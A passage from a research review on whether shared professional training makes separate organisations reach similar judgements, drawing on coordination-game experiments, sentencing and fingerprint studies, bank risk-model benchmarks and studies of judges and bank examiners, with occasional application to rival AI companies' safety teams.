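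That conclusion is tentative, because Orvis and colleagues had no control group. Answering the same kind of questionnaire twice, or spending an hour in conversation about anything, might have brought each team's answers closer together. The researchers tested the soldiers straight after the discussion, with a questionnaire instead of an exercise. Leaders varied considerably in how well they ran the sessions. Each team also learned to think like its own leader, so even if the gain was real and lasting, two teams with different leaders could have ended up further apart.

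### Matching a stranger

Coordination games are the main experimental test of Schelling's focal points. Players have no leader to imitate, often don't know who their partner is, and earn money only if they and their partner make compatible choices.

Two people can give the same answer without trying to match. If asked to name a flower, many people will say "rose" because it comes to mind first. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated this kind of agreement from deliberate coordination by putting questions to two groups. They asked one group simply to answer and paid the other for matching an unseen partner. The second group matched much more often, evidently because its members used what they knew about other people as well as their own first thoughts.

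The first group showed the kind of agreement that Simon's shared premises would produce, while the second group was looking for focal points. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) reports that researchers have widely replicated the finding that people easily identify focal points when every way of matching pays everyone the same.

In one set of games in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008), two players chose between options labelled X and Y, and each earned money only if both chose the same one. When every match paid each player $5, 76% chose X, so two players drawn at random would coordinate with probability 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64%. Coordination became harder when the payments differed.

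The researchers then changed the payments so that one player would earn $5.10 if both chose X and $5 if both chose Y, and the other player the reverse. Each player still earned far more by matching than by failing to match, yet expected coordination fell to 38%, below the 50% that two people would achieve by tossing coins. It was 46% with payments of $6 and $5, and 47% with $10 and $5.

A rate below 50% means that most players in one role chose X and most in the other did not. If a share p of the players in one role choose X, and a share q of those in the other, the chance of a match is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). With p = 0.76 and q = 0.28, for example, it is about 39%, although 52% of all players choose X. In the ten-cent game, the players who stood to gain from X were less likely to choose it than their partners were. In the games with larger differences, most players in both roles chose the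 option that paid them more.

These sums were small, and in a related game about Chicago skyscrapers Crawford and colleagues only asked people to imagine playing. Players might take more care when more money is involved. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), whose work Isoni and colleagues review, broadly replicated the results for X and Y and also tripled the payments. Higher stakes made players more likely to choose the obvious label when their interests were identical, but not when their interests conflicted.

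How the game is presented matters too. In a 2013 experiment by Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, players saw a board with two discs worth money and a base for each player. Each player privately claimed one or both discs, and if both claimed the same disc, neither was paid. An obvious solution was for each to take the disc nearer their own base. The table compares boards that offered this cue with boards on which the discs' positions favoured neither way of dividing them. The percentages are the players' expected earnings as a share of the money available.

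| Value of the two discs | Each disc near one player | Neutral positions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Here a small inequality in payoffs weakened the cue's effect but did not eliminate it, so the collapse in coordination that Crawford and colleagues found with a ten-cent difference was partly due to how they framed the choice. With discs worth 10 and 1, however, the cue made almost no difference. Knowing which decision their training makes obvious may be just as little help to two companies that would lose very different amounts by delaying a product.

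Unequal earnings and conflicting wishes usually go together, but a later experiment separated them. Isoni and colleagues used what they called the pizza night game, named after a couple who must choose between two pizza restaurants without communicating. One of them likes pizza more and will enjoy the evening more wherever they meet, but neither has a reason to prefer one restaurant. Even when one player earned 17 and the other only 4, players coordinated better in this game than when each wanted a different outcome. Inequality reduced coordination, but by less than conflict of interest did. Concealing the conflict didn't solve the problem, because players who knew only that their interests might differ followed the cue less often than players who knew their interests were the same.

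### Background, committees and messages

If focal points depend on background, as the answers from New Haven suggest, people from different countries should respond to different cues. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, tested this online with more than 1,000 participants, mostly from India and the United States. Players could match on any of three options. Two options each favoured a different player, and the third paid both equally but slightly less in total. Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a hint that made one of the unequal options stand out, while Americans responded more strongly to a hint that pointed to the equal option.

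Background evidently affects which hints people act on. But Jackson and Xing couldn't assign participants to a country at random, and India and the United States differ in much more than schooling. So their results are weak evidence about the effect of a particular course.

Organisations also tend to decide by committee, which may help them coordinate. Sitzia and Zheng (2019), in *Group behaviour in tacit coordination games with focal points*, had pairs of people play some of the board and X–Y games as a single player. The pairs chose the focal option more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs differed only slightly. *Groups Outperform Individuals in Tacit Coordination by Using Consensual and Disjunctive Salience* reports a similar advantage in three experiments. One explanation is that a group often adopts the answer most of its members favour. This filters out eccentric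 answers, so two committees drawn from the same population are more likely to agree than two of their members.

Majority voting makes separate committees agree more often than individuals do only if the members' first thoughts lean the same way. Suppose that 60% of graduates of some course would restrict a certain model. Two graduates deciding alone would agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. If two companies each had a committee of eleven graduates who voted independently and followed the majority, each committee would restrict the model about 75% of the time, and the two would agree about 63% of the time. But if restricting the model were the wrong decision, the committees would be wrong more often than the individuals.

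A simple message may help people coordinate more than either background or committees do. Cooper and colleagues (1993), whose experiments Isoni and colleagues also review, studied a game in which two players had to match but preferred different outcomes, each worth 600 points to one player and 200 to the other. Pairs reached the first player's preferred outcome in 19% of cases. The figure rose to 96% when that player could announce a choice in advance, without having to keep to it. Simply knowing that one of them had moved first raised it from 19% to 62%, even though the second player couldn't see what the first had chosen.

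This suggests one way separate organisations might coordinate without a commander, if they want their decisions to match. If one company announced its decision first, its rival could follow it. But their agreement would then come from the announcement rather than from shared education.

### Private codes and systems of teams

People who start with the same task and materials can still develop different ways of communicating through practice. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer (2003) created miniature firms in which one person described photographs of offices so that another could identify them quickly. Over many rounds, each firm developed its own shorthand. A crowded meeting room might become known by a single odd detail, which meant nothing to outsiders. Weber and Camerer then merged pairs of firms, and performance fell. Participants had overestimated how well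 the merged firms would do, and they tended to blame members of the other firm for difficulties caused by the two firms' different codes.

Each pair invented its own code while doing the work, so the codes could differ without any earlier difference in schooling. Safety teams that keep separate files of "significant" cases could similarly come to use the word differently. However, Weber and Camerer's participants were naming pictures, and any name worked as long as both people understood it. Real evidence may limit how much the meaning of a danger category can change, particularly if outsiders can see how each company applies it.

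Common understanding does seem to help within a team. Psychologists call it a *shared mental model* when members have similar ideas of the task, the equipment or each other's roles. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of shared mental models and other forms of team cognition. Teams with stronger shared cognition tended to work together and perform better. The link with performance remained after the researchers allowed for the teams' motivation and behaviour. But this is a correlation, and success may also help a team develop a common view. A team also has a joint task, and its members can correct one another as they work.

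Practices that help a single team can cause trouble among several. Lanaj and colleagues (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Decentralized Planning in Multiteam Systems*, studied sets of teams that had to work towards a common goal. When the teams planned for themselves, they showed more initiative and aimed higher, but they also took excessive risks and failed to coordinate. The harm outweighed the benefit, even though the teams shared a goal and belonged to one system.

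### Rival employers in the laboratory

None of these experiments randomly assigned people from competing employers to the same or different courses and then compared their decisions. Shattuck's officers had years of common schooling, but he had no comparison group of officers with a different education. Orvis and colleagues trained their participants themselves, but only for about an hour. A professional education takes years, and researchers can rarely decide who gets it.

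The coordination games also pay players only if they match, so even those with conflicting interests have a strong reason to agree. Rivals may lack that reason, since a safety team is not paid for agreeing with a competitor's, and its company may even prefer that the two decide differently.

Participants in these experiments also don't usually face pressure from an employer. Real teams answer to executives who know what a delay would cost, and their members may worry about promotion or being blamed for a false alarm. An experimenter can pay people unequal amounts, but a difference of a few dollars does not reproduce years of loyalty to a firm or an executive's power to overrule the team.

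Shattuck and Winner's group could also score a decision against the commander's own answer, but rival companies have no shared commander to give one. Experimenters could instead use cases whose true danger they already knew, though these may differ from the uncertain cases where a shared education is supposed to matter.

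## Trained professionals given the same case

Researchers have also given identical cases to practising professionals with years of training or experience and compared their separate answers. These studies show how much disagreement remains after training, but they almost never include an untrained comparison group, so most cannot show how much disagreement the training removed.

### Judges and underwriters

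In 1974 the federal judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, sentenced the same defendants on paper. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) analysed the answers of 50 judges. Over six weeks each judge received up to thirty presentence reports, in which a probation officer describes the offence and the defendant's background. Twenty of the reports described real cases of familiar types, with the names changed.

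In the first case, which involved extortion and racketeering, the harshest sentence was 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the lightest was 3 years. A few outliers can't explain the gap, because twelve judges imposed at least 15 years while another twelve imposed 8 years and a $20,000 fine or less. In 16 of the 20 cases, the judges disagreed about whether the defendant should go to prison at all. When Partridge and Eldridge excluded the five harshest and five lightest sentences in each case, the remaining judges still disagreed about prison in 12 cases.

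Only three of the 50 judges were consistently harsh or consistently lenient when Partridge and Eldridge ranked them in the thirteen cases that had the most sentences. Twenty-nine had an average rank within three places of the middle, yet 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. A judge who simply had a lower threshold for prison would have been near the harsh end every time, so these judges must have given different weight to different features of a case.

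Experience on the bench made no visible difference. The 32 judges who had served longest gave at least half of the most severe sentences in all 20 cases, and at least half of the most lenient in 14. Partridge and Eldridge examined experience partly because, if it produced consensus, training might substitute for it. However, their statistical test would have missed a modest effect, since it could generally detect only gaps of about 40 percentage points or more between the two groups.

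Sentencing is perhaps a harsh test of shared training, because the statutes the judges all knew left them a very wide choice. The judges also saw the defendants only on paper, and Partridge and Eldridge suspected that they had taken less care than they would in court. But the spread of sentences was much the same in the eight cases that most judges would have found familiar, where their own past sentences could guide them. In real courts, probation officers also differ in how they describe similar defendants, which probably adds to the disagreement.

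Working for one employer doesn't guarantee agreement either. In 2015 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave a series of cases to 48 underwriters at a large insurance company, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem noise*. Underwriters decide what premium to charge for a risk. Kahneman compared pairs of them by dividing the difference between their two premiums by the average of the two. Executives he asked expected a result of about 10%, such as premiums of $19,000 and $21,000, he says in an interview reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019).

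Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein later described the exercise in their book *Noise* (2021). Strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports a median difference of 55%, equivalent to premiums of $14,500 and $25,500. Among the company's claims adjusters, who decide what to pay out, it was 43%. Kahneman and Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that at an investment firm, any two analysts who valued a company from the same data differed by 44% on average.

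The 55% figure measures how much a customer's premium depends on which underwriter sets it. It is weak evidence about whether underwriters can tell a good risk from a bad one, because two underwriters could differ by half on every policy and still agree perfectly about which customers were riskiest, if one always charged more. Kahneman therefore went too far in concluding that the underwriters were wasting their time trying to assess risk.

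### Where fingerprint examiners disagree

Fingerprint comparisons, unlike criminal sentences, have a correct answer that researchers can know for certain. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, describe two tests that used pairs of prints with known answers. In the first, published in 2011, 169 examiners from many agencies each judged about 100 pairs from a pool of 744. One print in each pair was a *latent*, the kind of mark that people leave by accident at a crime scene, and the other was a clean print from a known person. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* points out that the common method American examiners follow gives them few standard criteria for the final decision.

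For each pair, an examiner could declare a match, exclude the person, or call the comparison inconclusive. Examiners declared a false match in only 0.1% of comparisons between different fingers, even though the researchers had chosen confusingly similar prints from an FBI database of some 580 million fingers. There were six such errors, and no two examiners made the same one. Wrong exclusions were far more common, at 7.5% of the pairs that came from the same finger, and 85% of examiners made at least one, often on the same pairs as their colleagues.

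Most of the remaining disagreement was over whether a pair of prints contained enough information for any conclusion. At least nine in ten examiners agreed on whether to declare a match or call the pair inconclusive for 73% of same-finger pairs. For different-finger pairs, that many agreed on whether to exclude in only 56% of cases.

Ulery and colleagues also asked the examiners how difficult they had found each comparison. When one examiner declared a match and rated the comparison medium or easier, a second examiner also declared a match 85% of the time, compared with 55% when the first had found it difficult. For exclusions, the figures were 77% and 50%. Examiners with common training and a common method therefore agreed much more often on clear prints than on unclear ones. A smudged print is weak evidence, but the examiners also had to decide how much detail was "sufficient", and their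 profession had no numerical threshold for this.

Some of the disagreement may arise earlier, when examiners choose which features to mark. Liu, Mi and colleagues (2017), in *Accuracy and reliability of feature selection by Chinese fingerprint examiners*, asked 92 examiners to mark the distinguishing features in a complex print. The examiners' choices differed significantly from one another's and from their own earlier attempts. Two people who apply the same standard to different features can easily reach different conclusions.

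About seven months after the first test, Ulery and colleagues gave 72 of their examiners 25 of the same pairs again, without telling them. The examiners repeated about nine in ten of their matches and exclusions overall, but only about seven in ten of those they had found difficult. On pairs of prints from different fingers, examiners contradicted themselves about 70% as often as they contradicted each other. So if two safety teams each judge a borderline model once and disagree, they may have no lasting difference in judgement, because either team might have decided differently on another day. Researchers would need repeated decisions from each team to find out.

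The first test, in which the same 72 examiners missed 8.8% of matches, also gives a rough measure of shared error. If their misses had been independent, two examiners would have missed the same match about 0.8% of the time (0.088 × 0.088). Ulery and colleagues estimated that a second examiner would repeat 19% of the first one's misses, which raises the figure to about 1.7%. The formula for correlated reviewers then gives a correlation of about 0.11. The examiners' common training could be responsible, but so could the prints, since a badly distorted mark might mislead any examiner, however trained.

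Examiners do seem to agree that a false identification is worse than a missed one. In a later test on palm prints, 226 examiners had a false match rate of 0.7% and missed 9.5% of true matches, which *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* interprets as a preference for avoiding false identifications. Members of a profession can evidently agree on which error is worse and still disagree about borderline cases. Their agreement may not come from training, because the courts give every examiner the same reason to fear identifying the wrong person.

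### Forty-three banks with the same portfolio

Banks offer a rare chance to compare how whole organisations judge identical material. A bank that trades in financial markets must hold capital against possible losses, and supervisors allow some banks to estimate the risk with their own models. To see how far the models differ, supervisors ask the banks to assess the same imaginary investments. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which drafts international banking standards, has run such exercises, and the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency, runs one regularly. The latest exercise, reported in the EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), covered all 43 EU banks that use their own market risk models, from 13 countries. They assessed portfolios that the EBA had built from 105 instruments, such as shares, bonds and currency contracts.

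The EBA measures the spread by comparing the first quartile of the banks' answers, Q₁, with the third, Q₃:

dispersion = (Q₃ − Q₁) / (Q₃ + Q₁).

The last column of the table converts this into euros, showing what a bank at the third quartile would report if a bank at the first quartile reported €100.

| What the banks calculated | Average dispersion | Third quartile if the first is €100 |
|---|---|---|
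| Current value of share-based instruments | 2% | €104 |
| Value at risk | 14% | €133 |
| Stressed value at risk | 27% | €174 |
| Incremental risk charge | 43% | €251 |

*Value at risk* here is the loss that a bank expects to exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. The stressed version repeats the calculation with data from a past crisis, and the incremental risk charge covers the danger that borrowers default or lose their credit rating. So the banks nearly agreed about what the shares were worth today, and disagreed more as they had to estimate rarer events. (Commodities were an exception, with a dispersion of 14% even for current values, but the exercise included only five such instruments and few banks reported on them.)

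Ambiguity only partly explains why the banks' figures differed. The rules let each bank choose which past crisis to use, for example, and the stressed figures were closer together among banks that had chosen the same one. Some banks had simply misunderstood the task. The dispersion in the current value of currency instruments fell from 19% in 2024 to 3% in 2025, mainly because the EBA had clarified how to record one type of contract. But a noticeable spread remained even among banks that all estimated value at risk by replaying past market movements.

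Market turbulence also appears to increase the spread. The dispersion in value at risk rose from 18% in the 2020 exercise to 27% in 2021. The EBA attributed the rise to the market upheaval of the Covid pandemic, which had fed into the models and magnified the differences between them. It did not think the models had become worse. Organisations whose methods agree in calm conditions may therefore agree less in a crisis.

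Supervisors had approved these banks' models and could ask banks with outlying prices to recalculate them before the risk calculations began. The banks also had a stake in the results, because a higher risk estimate means holding more capital. Given this scrutiny, a gap of €100 to €251 is striking, although supervisors considered most of the deviations justified.

### Formulas, panels and feedback

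The surest way to narrow the spread is to leave less to judgement. Banks can also calculate their capital with a standard formula, in which regulators rather than the bank set the risk weights. The formula's main component had an average dispersion of only 8% in the 2025 exercise, according to a press release from the EBA (2026). One of the remaining problems was how to assign shares to industry sectors, since even with a formula somebody has to decide which category a case belongs in.

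However, this kind of agreement comes from following a rule, not from judging alike, and if the weights are wrong, every bank will err in the same direction.

More detailed guidance on judgement has had mixed results. Since 2016 the EBA has been harmonising how banks model their loans. The EBA (2026) found in its report on credit risk that banks' estimates of how likely borrowers were to default converged for several types of loan between 2015 and 2024. Estimates of how much a bank would lose after a default showed no clear trend. The estimates were for the banks' real loans, so the convergence may partly reflect portfolios becoming more alike.

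Intelligence analysis is a closer parallel to doctrine because its written standards concern how to reason. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, the US intelligence agencies adopted common standards that require analysts, among other things, to explain their uncertainty and consider alternatives. *Better Together* (Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues, 2019) tested how consistently raters could apply those standards to intelligence products. According to the journal editorial *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, single raters were unreliable, and only groups of three or more gave a dependable assessment. If readers can't agree on whether a report meets the standards, the standards alone are unlikely to make analysts in separate agencies reason alike. The study did not test that directly, and analysts could disagree about whether a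 colleague had explained his uncertainty well but still reach the same conclusion about a foreign weapons programme.

Groups help because individual quirks partly cancel out, as they did in the coordination games. If the scores of two single raters correlate at R, the average scores of two separate panels of k raters should correlate at

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

With R = 0.4, for example, two panels of three would correlate at 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Averaging does not remove a mistake that all the raters have learned. Mandel and Tetlock (2018) suspect in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* that intelligence analysts have learned some mistakes of this kind. They argue that the profession's standards reflect the common sense of prominent insiders, that nobody has systematically tested the training based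 on those standards, and that some recommended practices may make analysis worse.

A second opinion can catch errors. Ulery and colleagues estimated that having another examiner independently check every exclusion would cut the share of matches that examiners missed from 8.8% to 1.7%. Having examiners recheck their own work months later would cut it only to 2.7%.

People who deliberate together don't necessarily learn to judge alike when apart. Judges in the Eastern District of New York, one of the districts in the sentencing study, had to consult two colleagues before each real sentence, and all ten who participated had done so for at least two years. Yet when they sentenced alone in the experiment, their prison terms for the same bank robber ranged from 5 to 15 years. Partridge and Eldridge presumed that consultation did bring the district's actual sentences closer together. If so, the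 effect depended on discussing each case with colleagues, which separate organisations don't do.

Settling a few contested issues would not have brought the sentences much closer together either. In one case, half the judges saw a defendant who was addicted to heroin, and the other half saw the same defendant with no record of addiction. The median sentence was the same in both groups. In two other cases, some judges also received a probation officer's recommendation, but their sentences were not significantly closer together than the other judges' sentences. The officer was fictitious, however, and the judges might have given more weight to a recommendation from an officer they knew.

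Evidence about feedback on outcomes is thin, because none of these studies gave it to some participants and withheld it from others. The fingerprint examiners never learned their results from the first test, and seven months later their rate of missed matches had not changed significantly. Practice without feedback evidently didn't improve them, but that doesn't prove that feedback would have. The credit-risk results are consistent with the idea that feedback helps. The estimates that converged were those of default, and a bank learns every year how many of its borrowers have defaulted, whereas the final loss on a defaulted loan can take years to become clear.

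Banks also learn from the exercises how their answers compare with everyone else's. The dispersion in value at risk has fallen from 27% to 14% since 2021, although calmer markets and clearer instructions probably contributed. Such feedback encourages an outlying bank to move towards the others, whether or not they are right. It may also have no effect. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that companies are usually surprised by how much their staff disagree and say they should address it, but don't unless somebody pushes hard.

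## Studies that separate the effect of training from the effect of the employer

A few real situations help to separate the effect of training on people's decisions from the effect of their employers. Some people take a course and return to the same job, so only their training has changed. In other cases, a rule requires staff from two agencies to judge the same bank, or doctors move to a new hospital and keep their old habits.

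### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

From 1976 to 1998 the Law and Economics Center, an American academic institute, ran an intensive two-week economics course for federal judges, almost half of whom attended. Henry Manne, who organised it, was prominent in a movement to apply economic reasoning to law. Corporations and pro-business foundations supplied much of the money, and the lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson.

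The course taught a general way of thinking rather than answers to particular cases. On the economic view of negligence, for example, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that loss. A $1,000 fence is worth building to avoid a 5% chance of a $50,000 accident, because 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500. Paul Michel, an appeals judge, wrote that the course had helped provide "a principled basis for deciding close cases", the cases where shared training ought to matter most.

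Judges who sign up for an economics course may already be changing their minds about regulation. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) reduces this problem by using the way the Center filled its places. The Center invited all federal judges to apply and admitted them first come, first served. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course was oversubscribed and late applicants had to wait for another session, so the year in which a judge attended depended partly on the queue. Republican appointees were a little more likely to attend than Democratic ones, but party did not predict when a judge attended.

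The study compares each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Suppose Judge Adams attends in 1980 and Judge Brown in 1985. Between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, the share of Adams's votes that go against regulators rises from 40% to 60%, while Brown's rises from 45% to 49%. The estimated effect is (60 − 40) − (49 − 45) = 16 percentage points. Subtracting Brown's change removes the effect of anything that affected both judges, such as a new law or a change in the political mood. Courts also assign cases roughly at random, so judges should not have received an unusual set of cases after the course.

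Ash and colleagues' main comparison excludes judges who never attended the course, because their decisions already differed and were following a different trend. The results therefore can't show how the course would have affected people who never wanted to take it.

### What changed after the course

The data cover about 200,000 decisions by the circuit courts, which hear appeals, and about a million criminal sentences from the district courts, which hold trials. After the course, appeals judges voted against federal labour and environmental agencies about 16 to 17 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison.

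The appeals judges' shift seems to have been confined to the subjects the course covered. In a smaller sample of appeals that other researchers had labelled liberal or conservative, judges became more conservative in labour and regulation cases, though the size of the change is very uncertain, with estimates from 5 to 30 points. In all other cases the estimates ran from about 2 to 6 points, and Ash and colleagues could not distinguish them from zero. If the judges had simply picked up conservative politics from the course, their votes on free speech and civil rights should have shifted too, although the sample could easily have missed a small change.

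The prison sentences are harder to explain, because criminal law was a small part of the curriculum. A judge who had learned to think about incentives might have passed harsher sentences to deter crime, or more lenient ones because of the burden prison places on taxpayers and the defendant's family. Economics does not settle which consideration should matter more. The effect was 8 points for offences unrelated to drugs and 4 points for drug offences, and the latter was not statistically significant. One possible reason for the difference is that Friedman, according to a former director of the course, always began his lectures with the legalisation of recreational drugs.

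Judges' language changed as well. Ash and colleagues measured how closely the wording of each opinion resembled a list of terms from law and economics, such as "externality" and "transaction costs". Among judges who attended before 1987, the resemblance increased by about half a standard deviation. This effect was smaller when later years were included, and it disappeared in the long run. The effect on votes against agencies was more stable.

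The effect on language may have faded partly because other judges caught up. By the 1980s economic ideas had spread to almost every area of law, and judges could learn them without attending the course. When the researchers included judges who had never attended, the effect on language was no longer significant, but the effects on agency cases and prison sentences remained. Judges who took the course and judges who didn't may therefore have come to write in similar terms while still voting differently, which would have made the profession look more united than it was.

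### Doubts about the size of the effect

Ash and colleagues warn that the course may not account for all of the 16 to 17 points, because judges' votes on the agencies already seem to have been moving in the same direction in the three years before they attended. Some judges may have applied because their views were changing, and the course may only have reinforced the change. The earlier trend disappears in several versions of the analysis, including one that allows each judge a separate trend over time, and the effect of the course remains. But the researchers say they can't rule out this explanation. The result also depends on giving each year of each judge's record equal weight, and it disappears if courts and years with more cases count for more.

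After the two weeks of lectures, the Center sent judges further reading and invited them to advanced courses and other events. Republican appointees who attended the course were also more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers. Some of the course's effect may therefore come from friendships and later contacts rather than from the lectures.

Two measures bear on whether the training improved the judges' decisions, but neither proves much. Ash and colleagues cite an earlier study by Baye and Wright, which found that parties were less likely to appeal against antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. But later judges did not cite the opinions of those who had taken the Manne course any more often than before. There is also no independent standard for checking whether a vote against an environmental agency was correct.

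### The spread among judges

The study is fairly good evidence that training can change what experienced professionals decide. It is not evidence that training makes their decisions more alike, because a course that moves some judges in one direction can leave them further from everyone else.

Suppose that all judges vote against an agency in 40% of cases on average, and the course raises this by 16 points for anyone who takes it. If f is the share of judges who attend and δ is the effect in percentage points, the course increases the variance of judges' voting rates by

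f × (1 − f) × δ².

If attenders and non-attenders start out alike and a course moves every attender equally, judges will disagree more when half of them have taken it than when none or all of them have. Suppose the course moves each attender by 16 points and the standard deviation was originally 10 points, which is a variance of 100. If half the judges attend, the variance rises by 0.5 × 0.5 × 16² = 64 to 164, and the standard deviation rises to 12.8. If everyone attends, the standard deviation stays at 10.

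If the judges who attended had started out 16 points less hostile to agencies than those who stayed away, the course would have closed the gap between the groups. And if it had a larger effect on judges who began furthest from the lecturers' views, attenders would have become more like one another. The study reports only average changes, so it can't show whether they did.

Appeals judges usually sit in panels of three, so the court records might allow a more direct test of whether two judges who had both taken the course voted together more often than a pair on the same panel in which only one had. But panel members discuss the case, so any agreement is hard to attribute to training. Two judges on different courts would be a better comparison, though they rarely receive the same case.

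### Finance training for utility commissions

A field experiment with public utility commissions comes closer to testing separate organisations. In the United States and Canada, these commissions set the prices that gas and electricity companies may charge and the return their shareholders may earn. Shareholders in a riskier company should receive a higher return, and finance theory has standard ways to calculate how much higher. Shlomit Azgad-Tromer and Eric Talley, two legal scholars, compared a dozen years of commission rulings with these calculations and found large, systematic differences. They then examined what happened after some commissioners and their staff received intensive training in finance.

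The participating commissions began to set returns more in line with the theory, as Ash and colleagues also note in their review of related work. The improvement was moderate compared with untrained groups. It is still relevant because the trained commissions had no common superior to impose the method on them, and each continued to work under its own state or provincial law.

Training can move organisations towards a common standard without bringing them closer together. Suppose the theory implies a return of 7%, and two commissions allow 9% and 11%. If training moves each one a quarter of the way to 7%, they will allow 8.5% and 10%, and the gap between them will shrink from 2 points to 1.5. But if the commission at 9% moves to 7.5% and the other ignores the training, the gap will grow to 3.5 points. In both cases, the average return they allow moves closer to 7%.

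Elected commissions also allowed significantly lower returns than appointed ones. Elected commissioners need the votes of people who pay gas and electricity bills, and a better understanding of finance doesn't remove that pressure. However, elections weren't assigned to states at random, and states that elect commissioners may differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the training experiment.

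### Two supervisors for the same bank

Bank supervision shows the employer's influence more clearly. Many American banks operate under a state charter and answer to both their state's banking department and a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). A 1994 act led state and federal examiners to alternate their inspections, 12 or 18 months apart, mainly to spare banks two inspections in the same year. Both rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in serious trouble), using the same rules.

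Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation as a natural experiment. Banks can choose a charter partly because they expect a lenient supervisor, so a simple comparison of state and federal ratings would mix up the supervisors' standards with differences between the banks. Under the rotation, examiners alternate on a fixed schedule. A bank is no more likely to be in trouble when federal examiners arrive than when state examiners do, so any lasting difference between their ratings should come from the examiners.

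If federal and state examiners had applied the same standard, each should have made about half of the downgrades. Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62% of them. At banks that the Federal Reserve supervised, it made 73%. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, so a typical bank's rating worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. In the study's main analysis, switching from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the usual variation in that bank's ratings over time.

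Ratings have six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Federal examiners were tougher on all six, but the difference was largest for management, where Agarwal and colleagues thought examiners had the most discretion under the common rules.

The study may underestimate the difference, because some banks tidied up their accounts in the two quarters before a federal visit. It also covers mostly healthy banks, since only those rated 1 or 2 could join the rotation. One of the four researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a possible source of bias towards the federal side, but the rotation and the count of downgrades don't depend on anyone's view of which side was right.

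### Why state examiners were more lenient

The best explanation is that state supervisors had more to lose from a downgrade. A poor rating can raise a bank's costs, restrict its business, or hasten its closure or sale to an out-of-state company. State officials are likely to care about the local jobs and loans that could disappear, while federal officials can give more weight to the stability of the banking system. State supervisors may therefore have had a higher threshold for downgrading a bank, even when they agreed with federal examiners about its condition.

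To test this, Agarwal and colleagues looked at local economic conditions. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 50% wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 20% wider when house price growth was one standard deviation lower. Examiners' education doesn't change when the local economy weakens, so a difference in training alone can't easily explain why the gap grew.

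Training might still play a part. In a recession, more banks are close to the boundary between two ratings, so a small difference in how examiners learned to read accounts could affect more decisions. The study records ratings but not the risk estimates behind them, so it can't fully separate this possibility from a difference in incentives.

The evidence gave less support to the suspicion that examiners go easy on banks because they hope to work there. In states where more examiners later found work in the financial sector, state ratings were closer to federal ones. A 2012 draft by Agarwal and colleagues had named "regulatory capture", meaning the industry's influence over its regulator, as part of the explanation, but they found no support for it in the later version. State examiners were especially lenient towards large banks, but these banks pay higher fees to the state, employ more people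 and are harder to understand, so this finding fits several explanations.

The study also offers some evidence that training brings state and federal ratings closer together. The ratings were closer in states that spent a larger share of their banking department's budget on training, and in states with more experienced examiners. A one-standard-deviation cut in the training share was associated with a gap about 10% wider, a fifth of the corresponding figure for unemployment. But states choose how much to spend, and a state that takes bank supervision seriously may both train its examiners well and resist local pressure. The spending figures also don't show what the examiners learned.

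State leniency may have done harm. Banks failed more often in states where the gap between federal and state ratings was wide, and a bank was more likely to get into severe difficulty if federal examiners had rated it more harshly than state examiners in the past. The second finding is partly circular, because the study identified severe difficulty by the supervisors' own ratings of 4 and 5. Failures are a more independent measure, but a weak economy can cause both bank failures and lenient ratings. Agarwal and colleagues therefore do not claim that leniency caused the failures.

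Before the rotation, state and federal supervisors both examined these banks in the same period. The researchers compared ratings before and after the change with those of similar banks whose supervision had stayed the same. Ratings became more lenient once the supervisors took turns. The researchers attribute this to the tougher supervisor having prevailed while both were involved. If so, joint examination had hidden a difference in standards that appeared once each supervisor decided alone.

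### How much training the examiners shared

State and federal examiners shared some training. In 1979 Congress set up the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) to make federal examinations more consistent, and told it to run schools for examiners that state employees could also attend. FFIEC's *About the Examiner Education Office* reported in 2004 that more than 50,000 participants had attended.

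That total makes the common training look more important than it was. The *Joint Review of the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's Training Program* (1999), by the inspectors general of four federal agencies, found that member agencies used the shared courses to supplement their own programmes, which gave new examiners the training they needed to qualify. In 1997 the five member agencies spent about $1.5 million on the shared courses, about an eighth of direct spending, and $10.7 million on their own. Few people attended another agency's courses.

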